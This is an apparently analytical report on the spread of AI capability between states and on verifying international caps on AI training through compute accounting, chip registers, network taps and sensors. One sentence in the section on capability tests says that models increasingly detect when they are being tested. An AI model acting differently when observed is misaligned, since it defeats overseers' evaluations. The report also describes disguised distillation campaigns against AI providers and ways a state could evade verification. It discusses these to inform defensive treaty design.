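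In June, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign against it so far (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation too (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

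China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and without legal basis, and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of double standards has some force. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

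Whether this conduct is lawful depends on the part in question. Training on another model's answers may break no law, and even the American advisory described distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Doing so against the provider's terms is a breach of contract, which is usually a matter for civil courts. Opening accounts under false identities may be fraud. An analysis in Just Security urges the US government to respond with its existing legal powers, but doesn't establish that a court would find the companies liable. Hannas and Chang listed breach of contract among illegal transfers, so by their classification much of the alleged distillation would not count as lawful spread.

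Even if every accusation is true, it is hard to know how much the accused companies gained. Epoch assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have obtained about 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into smaller models. These estimates are based on the number of answers logged, but an answer's value depends on how the developer used it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

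A company that did not distill rival models would make a useful comparison. ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling them in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If ByteDance kept pace with its Chinese competitors anyway, distillation would look less essential. But ByteDance is only one company, and it also differs from those competitors in money, staff and chips.

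Kimi K3 shows how ambiguous such evidence can be. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why the model did so well on some tasks and so much worse at hacking. A model trained on another model's answers would plausibly be strongest on the kinds of tasks for which its developer had collected the most answers. But it would have much the same strengths and weaknesses if the developer had concentrated on coding or tuned it to well-known tests.

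### Theft, known and unknown

Some transfers are plainly criminal. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, collects cases of Chinese economic espionage against American companies. Hackers stole part of Google's source code in an operation the company disclosed in 2010. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed her computer screen to get around security measures and stole trade secrets for a can coating that several companies had spent about $120 million developing. A jury convicted her in 2021.

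Few of the best-known cases concern AI. The main exception is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department charged in 2024 with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

ITIF argues that such cases are part of a deliberate state effort that uses hackers, companies, students and recruitment programmes. If so, prosecutions would show only a small part of that effort, because prosecutors need a theft that someone noticed, a suspect they can name and evidence they are willing to present in court. Prosecutions are also slow. A 2018 indictment covered hacking that began in 2006, and a 2021 indictment covered hacking that began in 2011. At that pace, a theft from an AI laboratory in 2025 might not lead to an indictment until the mid-2030s.

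A lack of reported thefts could also mean that there were few thefts. After the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, the security company FireEye counted fewer than 10 intrusions by Chinese state-backed groups in mid-2016, down from 60 in early 2013. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might only have become stealthier. The count fits either a real decline or better concealment, so it can't support an estimate of how many intrusions went undetected.

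The lag suggests, though only weakly, that Chinese developers don't routinely steal whole American models for public release. A company that regularly stole the parameters of the latest American models could release something equally good within weeks, and no Chinese developer has done so consistently. The lag is little evidence against the theft of methods, which still take months to apply, and no evidence against a government using a stolen model in secret.

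### What "most" can mean

Nearly all transfers of AI capability are lawful if each transfer counts equally. NeurIPS alone accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, and users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models hundreds of millions of times. Thefts would be a tiny fraction of the total even if there were a thousand times as many as are known. But one stolen set of parameters could be worth more than all the papers at a conference, so counting transfers can't establish how capability spreads.

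If routes are weighted by how much they contribute to capability, it is unproven that most of the spread is lawful. Suppose distillation gives a follower the effect of three times its actual compute. That would close about half of a tenfold compute gap, measured in multiples (√10 is roughly 3.2). Whether most of the catching-up was lawful would then depend largely on whether distillation counts as lawful. The threefold figure is illustrative, but it is within the range Epoch considers plausible.

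Assigning each route a share of the spread may not make sense. An engineer hired from a rival may know which outputs are worth collecting, a paper may explain how to train on them, and the company still needs chips to do it. If the model would have failed had any one of these been missing, there is no correct way to divide the credit among them.

"Unseen" needs a similar qualification, because most routes leave some record. Anthropic found in its logs even exchanges that the senders had tried to disguise. But almost nobody records whether the recipient learned something and built it into a model. This is also true of stolen knowledge, so some of the unobserved spread is unlawful.

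The judgement that most transfers are legal is based on well-documented routes, large counts of papers, hires and downloads, and the opinion of specialists such as Hannas and Chang. The stronger claim, that followers get most of their capability legally, is plausible for a field that publishes so much, but it is an inference, and a few undetected thefts or a court ruling on distillation could make it false.

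## Why does lawful spread weaken verification?

A Verifier looks for acts that the agreement forbids. Hiring an engineer from abroad or adopting a method from a rival's paper does not breach a cap on training, so the state does not have to declare it and the Verifier has no reason to investigate. But the state's developers still learn from these lawful acts, and they will need less time to break the agreement if their government later decides to cheat.

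### The warning margin

Whether others can stop a violation in time depends on three delays. B is the time the violator needs to build the forbidden capability once it starts to cheat, D is the time others need to detect the attempt, and R is the time they then need to respond. The warning margin is B − D − R.

Suppose B is 18 months, D is 6 and R is 5, so the margin is 7 months. Over the next few years, the state's companies hire people with frontier experience and study what others publish. B falls to 8 months, and the margin falls to −3. Inspectors still find the secret project after six months, but the response now takes effect three months after the violator has what it wanted. To restore the old margin, the others would have to detect and respond within one month instead of eleven.

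Learning can shorten B only so far, because a violator may also need chips and a building to put them in. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take twelve. A state that already has 20,000 chips in a disused mine doesn't need that construction time, and may lack mostly knowledge. Better methods would also let it manage with fewer chips, which would weaken any fixed cap and make the project harder to find, so D may grow while B shrinks.

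Open withdrawal gives other states more warning than cheating does. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, roughly a quarter required four months' notice or less. If a state gave four months' notice, kept to the cap during that time, and then needed eight more months to build, the others would have twelve months to complete a five-month response, because they would not have to detect the withdrawal first.

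Gan models catch-up time, which corresponds to B, for a leader and a follower that agree to pause. In the simplest version, the follower gains an amount a each month from its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap through diffusion. If the leader halts with a gap of G, a follower that keeps going catches up in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

A fuller version of the model lets compute grow and better AI speed up research. In this version, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. Halving the rate of diffusion extends this to 14.9 months. Gan does not separate lawful learning from theft. The model's estimate that diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress is derived from the assumed lag and catch-up time, not measured.

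A follower that started with the same lag and speed but relied entirely on its own research would catch up in only six months. Spread may therefore do the most damage when a follower learns from it how to do frontier research. Copying an AI model closes part of the gap once, but an experienced team keeps raising *a*. The mathematical model includes only part of this effect, because the follower's research speeds up as its AI improves but not as its people become more skilled.

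B can also shrink without any spread. As compute grows during Gan's pause, the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, although the visible gap stays the same. A system that takes ten months to detect a secret advance would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

How much a thin margin matters depends on what a state expects to gain by cheating. Gan treats the pause as a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, a 32% chance that others discover the attempt in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, though a state that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, because winning would endanger the winner. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race,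 while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, and even weak verification might give it that much confidence. Both sets of payoffs are illustrative, and leaders who expect to control what they build will be more tempted to cheat.

### Screening job moves

A verifier might try to monitor the transfers themselves. Suppose 1,000 AI specialists change jobs across a border in a year, and 10 of them carry protected knowledge, which they have no right to pass on. A screening system catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It produces about 9 true alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly 15% of the people it flags carry protected knowledge. If only one of the 1,000 did, the system would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one true one.

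For half the alarms to be true, the system would have to flag fewer than 1% of innocent movers. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 8 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two reviews of the same CV, for example, would tend to flag the same innocent people, so the second would remove fewer false alarms.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Existing screening methods give little reason to expect high accuracy. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their personnel, yet, as Scher notes, scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could usefully prompt a closer look, which is reasonable for a few dozen names and much less so for thousands. (A whistleblower who reports a particular project starts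 from better odds.)

Even a perfect system would miss most of the problem. It would flag all 10 people with protected knowledge and clear the other 990, many of whom have experience that shortens B and that they are free to use. The 10 true alarms would be evidence of broken contracts or secrecy laws, not of a breach of the cap.

### Transparency and security

The Verifier could ask for more access instead. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so often refuse. In its model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. More access makes the monitoring state more likely to detect secret arming, but that state may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. A deal has to allow enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state is tempted to exploit what it sees. If deterring cheating takes more access than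 the monitored state can safely give, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow it. The outside world was never reassured, which contributed to the 2003 war.

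Lawful spread makes the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman find that the faster and more reliably a state can arm, the more closely others must monitor it, and they give the example of a state already proficient in nuclear technology. Hiring and study similarly make a state more proficient in AI, which raises the minimum access that verification requires without making that access any safer to grant.

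How intrusive inspections must be also depends on the activity being banned. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons, which happens slowly at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which is a small, quick activity that could happen at many military bases. The second ban would need far more intrusive inspections. A very large training run resembles producing the material, whereas experiments with new training methods are more like turning it into weapons.

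An AI inspection may expose the capability itself. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code to check for forbidden methods learns how the laboratory trains its models. Inspection then becomes another route of diffusion and shortens B for the inspecting state. Scher suggests that AI software could read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules, though inspectors would need to know that nobody had tricked the software or hidden code from it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure hardware that could prove compliance without revealing anything else. But it predicts that confirming over the long term that a state is not developing threatening technologies would require monitoring its "entire research ecosystem".

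Coe and Vaynman's theory does not fit AI perfectly. They assume that monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm, whereas screening job moves would produce mostly false alarms. The trade-off should also be milder for AI than in the theory's hardest cases, because private companies run most of the American laboratories, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on the country. That advantage shrinks as armies and intelligence agencies come to use the same companies' models.

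Their theory also implies that if monitoring exposed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, even with a state that could arm quickly against a rival that responds slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off than without a deal, while both sides would save the cost of an arms race. A negative warning margin therefore doesn't rule out an agreement by itself. But the monitoring has to be very good, and no amount of access would let inspectors see what engineers have learned. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting the training run in which engineers apply that knowledge.

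### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses and not others. It points to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspection would expose. In what the paper calls the "dead zone", military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated, so an agreement needs intrusive inspections, but states can't allow them because they would expose too many other secrets.

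They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so satellites could tell them apart. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. By contrast, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

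Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. States accepted inspections anyway because the technology has few other uses, and inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's forces.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because military systems will look like civilian ones. Telling them apart will require access to their inner workings, which they expect states to refuse because so much else depends on the same technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise rates AI's civilian and military uses as inseparable, a worse score than it gives nuclear technology.

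This verdict is an extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. More importantly, they ask whether states could restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. But a cap on training applies to every run above a certain size, so the Verifier can measure the run without knowing its purpose.

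*The Manhattan Trap* applies the same theory to superintelligence and reaches a more hopeful answer. It accepts that controlling AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But a project to build superintelligence would currently need the very largest data centres, which distinguishes it from most civilian AI, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has built it. States could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that serve their armed forces. The paper concedes that its case weakens if developers can distribute training across many sites or need much less compute. Lawful spread can reduce the compute needed, because a follower that learns more efficient methods can fit a forbidden project into a data centre of ordinary size.

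Design can also change how easy it is to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that a 2024 paper by Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to argue that making this distinction easier is crucial for future verification. The missile silos of the 1970s are an encouraging precedent, although the two governments did not build them to make satellite verification easier.

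### How spread can help a Verifier

Diffusion can also help verification by giving inspectors experience with the methods they check. Inspectors who have never trained a large model would struggle to judge whether a training log is plausible, or whether the declared compute could have produced the declared model. When two countries' researchers have studied together and worked for the same companies, news of an unusual project can also travel in both directions.

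One person can reveal what a state has hidden. For years after the Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear one, and the United States learned of them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A state may also want to disclose what it is doing. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow they were not secretly building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack.

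Several proposals for AI rely on openness. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could freely question employees and examine the hardware. *AI 2040 Plan A* would make research ideas fully public. One commenter in a discussion of the plan argued for almost the opposite, saying that governments should vet researchers and make it a serious crime to pass on what they know, because slower research is most of the benefit.

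The warning margin helps to compare these positions because openness shortens both B and D. If openness cut B from 18 months to 14 and D from 6 to 1, with R still 5, the margin would rise from 7 months to 8. If it cut B to 8 and D to 1, the margin would fall to 2. The first case may be too favorable to openness, because a government planning a secret project would choose people without foreign ties and keep them away from conferences. Openness would therefore shorten D least for the projects that are most important to detect.

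A follower's dependence on the leader can also help. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for slowing American companies partly on the grounds that China would slow down too, because its companies would have less capable American models available to them. This holds only while the follower needs the leader's models.

### Flows, capabilities and conduct

An agreement can limit flows, capabilities or conduct. Flows are movements of people, methods, models, chips or money between countries. A capability is something a state could do if it chose. Conduct is what the state actually does, such as training a model above an agreed cap.

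Limits on the flow of knowledge are the hardest to verify, for the same reasons that job moves are hard to screen. Scher expects that keeping today's algorithms and data secret would delay violators at first but wouldn't provide continuing assurance, partly because an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge that is hard to protect. Transfers that states have agreed to make are much easier to check. Harack and colleagues examine agreements in which one state shares AI knowledge with another, so both know what is supposed to be shared. The main obstacle in these agreements is that the recipient may be unable to show that it won't misuse what it has received.

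The Verifier can test AI capabilities, within limits. Scher reasons that if an agreement has frozen both compute and research, an unexplained improvement in a model suggests that someone has made forbidden progress. But the Verifier can test only the models it can obtain, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and researchers cannot reliably predict what a given amount of compute and data will produce. Scher therefore treats a surprising result only as a reason to investigate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the Verifier must also make sure a state has submitted the right model. A state with skilled people, good methods and idle chips also has a capability that no test of its existing models would reveal.

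Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states manage behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology, though they acknowledge that others can then respond only after the damage is done. They are referring to the use of a system. A rule about training applies earlier, when there may still be time to respond, and it covers an act that needs chips and electricity. Lawful spread changes how soon a forbidden training run could succeed and how small it could be, but it does not make the run legal or remove chips that inspectors have already counted.

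Negotiators can allow for this without tracking anyone's career. Harack and colleagues assume, in designing their verification schemes, that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will learn to train across many small sites. Similarly, the parties in the invented example could have assumed from the start that B was 8 months and required detection and response within that time. They would then have been prepared for the later hiring. But they would also have had to accept closer inspections from the first day, and Coe and Vaynman's cases show how often states refuse those.

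## Can monitoring computing power make up for it?

The usual answer in the literature is to let knowledge move and verify what states do with their chips. An engineer who joins a company in a rival state needs thousands of chips, as well as her experience, to train a large model. If the Verifier knows where those chips are and how they are being used, it may not need to know what she learned in her last job.

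Baker and colleagues base their scheme on compute accounting, which means checking that permitted activity explains all large-scale use of AI chips. A Verifier could in principle account for electricity or algorithms instead, but this would be more intrusive because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. The scheme covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so it does not affect small laboratories or ordinary computer owners.

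### Balancing the account

The declared data centre with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours available in a year, and its owner reports how they were used, such as for training a model or answering customers' questions. To test the report, Baker and colleagues would have the Verifier re-run a random part of the declared work on a secure computer and compare the results. The Verifier also has to look for violations that the owner reports honestly, such as a model that lacks a required approval or training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. It then checks that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden project, and that there is no large collection of undeclared chips.

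If the state passes all four checks, it can't have used compute in a forbidden way on a large scale. But a cheat has to defeat only one check, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. A state could also split a violation between a declared site and a hidden one, keeping each part just under the limit. Baker and colleagues would therefore set a stricter limit for each part than for the whole.

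The Verifier has to account for chip-hours precisely, because even a small leftover could be enough for a forbidden training run. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 4% of what the data centre can do in a year. If the Verifier's estimate of the year's work could be wrong by 5%, it could miss an entire run of that size.

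### Chip features, network taps and sensors

Three kinds of equipment could supply the evidence, and Baker and colleagues think that each could eventually do the whole job. (They add whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as independent checks.)

Some of the equipment is inside the chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential Computing runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read, and can certify which program ran. A chip with these features could log its own activity for confidential analysis, which would give the Verifier its clearest view. Some versions are already common because companies want them for ordinary security. But Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government, and a state has little reason to trust security features designed by a rival's companies. A state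 might have to replace many of its chips before this kind of monitoring could be used.

A network tap sits on the cables between chips and captures the data they exchange. Chips that train a model together have to pass intermediate results to one another, so this traffic reveals a great deal about the work, but it also contains the owner's secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes having the tap turn each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and giving the Verifier only the hashes. The Verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data into an isolated computer, which checks it against the rules and releases only an answer in an agreed form. If the owner substituted innocent data, its hash would not match.

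Random checks work well against a large violation. If a forbidden run takes up 4% of the records, a sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the run shrinks to a twenty-seventh of that size, the chance falls to 14%, and the Verifier needs to sample about 2,000 records to raise it to 95%. Software could check that many. These figures hold only if the software recognises forbidden work, which may be harder than drawing the sample.

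Sensors outside the chips measure physical quantities such as power use. The readings show roughly how hard the chips are working, and the Verifier compares this with what the declared work should have required. The readings alone don't identify the work, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to distinguish kinds of computing by power use when the owner is trying to mislead. A small project could also go undetected within the sensors' margins of error, so sensors would become less useful sooner than random checks as forbidden projects shrink.

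Scher and Thiergart find a cruder measure promising. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with other chips. The slow connections could still carry text answers to customers, but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

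States can't yet rely on any of the more advanced equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the on-chip and off-chip layers until engineers have solved a long list of problems. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development, though they thought one design for a secure processor attached to existing chips could be ready for use in less than two years. The working draft sets targets of installation within weeks or months and a cost of less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Nobody has yet tested this system in a laboratory, and it would still need guards, cameras and inspections to prevent tampering.

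A mismatch would also need an explanation, since a fingerprint may fail to match because someone cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Excusing every anomaly as a fault makes cheating safer, while treating every fault as a violation soon causes the agreement to collapse. The working draft recommends that the parties measure the usual rate of false alarms in advance and agree on the steps of an investigation.

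### Registers of chips and reports on their use

Finding undeclared chips depends more on records of who bought them than on equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. But a violator needs only a certain number of untracked chips, even if they are a tiny share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A project with 3,200 H100s would need about 0.2% of that.

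Ownership records don't show who is using the chips, because a state or company can rent them from a cloud provider in another country. Baker and colleagues would therefore require declarations from large users as well as owners. A cloud provider is well placed to notice a forbidden project before an international inspector does. If the provider fails to report one, the other parties have some reason to suspect it was involved.

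Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow down the location. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity.

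Sources disagree about whether the technology for tracking chips is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available and largely built into Nvidia's products already. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a tracking requirement, says prototypes run on H100s.

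American law has so far moved away from general reporting. A 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued that same month, required licences to export advanced chips and the parameters of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The licence applications would have given the government a record of who was buying chips around the world. The Commerce Department dropped the rule that May, as the law firm Akin Gump described in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In March 2026 the department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

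The main proposal still pending is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, which could be a location check or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a buyer could prepare for them.

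Even if Congress passes it, the bill will do only part of what an agreement needs. The American government would learn where exported chips are, but other governments would learn nothing about chips in the United States. The bill would also reveal little about how buyers use the chips. An earlier draft postponed any collection of performance data until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai raises the concern that such rules could bring servers at European and Asian research institutions within reach of American regulators. A shared register under an international body might meet that objection, but the parties would then have to disclose their own chips.

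### How better methods erode a fixed limit

Compute accounting relies on a fixed estimate of how much compute a dangerous project needs, but that amount falls as knowledge of better methods spreads. Running at about 40% of their rated speed, as before, around 3,200 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years the same capability takes a twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 120 H100s for 90 days. A violator can achieve this reduction just by learning the better methods, without a new chip factory or data centre.

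According to Barnett, developers in monitored data centres can reach the dangerous capability without exceeding the cap, so the parties have to lower the cap. Barnett adds that violators can reach the capability with collections of chips too small for anyone to monitor. Lowering the cap doesn't address these collections unless the Verifier can find them.

The tripling is close to older estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on several, including 2.5-fold a year for image recognition, 2.7-fold for the initial training of language models and 3.2-fold for the cost of running them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold for modern models. The lowest estimate is 1.6-fold, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds the data and model size fixed.

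Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Unlike most earlier figures, this includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is based on the least compute any developer has used to reach a given score. Its estimates from 2023 to 2025 models are 16-fold to 60-fold a year, and its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

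| Source of the rate | Compute saving per year | H100s needed for 90 days, after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | about 780 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5× to 3.2× | about 100 to 200 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | about 15 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | about 3 (400 to less than 1) |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | less than 1 (400 to less than 1) |

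Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold yearly gain is the best replacement for the illustrative tripling, because it is recent and covers all of training. At that rate, the violator would need only three chips after three years. But Epoch calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, their models may be better at tests than at real work, and the usual method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software. A tenfold yearly gain would also imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, and Epoch doubts that changes in the models' design could account for so much. Three more years at that pace are possible enough to plan for, but the evidence is too weak to forecast them. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed cap would eventually fail, because the project would need only 120 chips after seven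 years instead of three.

DeepSeek-V3 suggests how much computing power a single developer can save. It took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips for similar or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that training used 2,048 chips, which implies that it lasted about eight weeks. Some observers doubt these figures, which also exclude any failed attempts. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so better methods had evidently not removed its need for computing power.

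### Would a cap slow the methods too?

If developers need large amounts of compute to find better methods, a compute cap might slow the research that would otherwise make it less effective. Barnett tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the analysis that Scher cites. For each of 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the power of the hardware. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s.

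However, the FLOP used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed negligible computation. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a fairly low cap might then slow research. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in papers, so the true totals, including failures and later full-scale tests, must be higher. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully or run their chips for longer. He concludes that a cap alone is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

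*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for hope. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models to see how much each contributed. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

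They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives the transformer an advantage of more than 300-fold. The switch to transformers, together with a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, accounts for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

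This changes what the yearly rates mean. A developer who adopted the transformer once and then kept buying chips would appear to get more efficient every year relative to someone still using LSTMs, even without inventing anything further. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, that part of the measured progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

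There are several reasons not to count on it. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch points out that applying the results to modern training requires a large extrapolation. The experiments also didn't test training data, which Epoch suspects is behind most of the improvement. Distillation is one way better data saves compute. In an early case, a smaller model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A violator with access to a strong model's outputs could make such savings without its own research programme.

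*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that developers found methods that work well at large scale because they were building ever larger models. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work on small ones, and nobody has yet observed AI research under such a limit. Even the shrunken project in the example, with 120 chips, would perform about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly thirty times the 2023 compute budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their results, so methods that need scale would still work for it.

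### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Better methods also help the leading developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, which helps developers with the largest budgets stay ahead.

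Falling chip prices add to both effects. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If efficiency also triples yearly, the cost of a given capability falls about 90-fold in three years.

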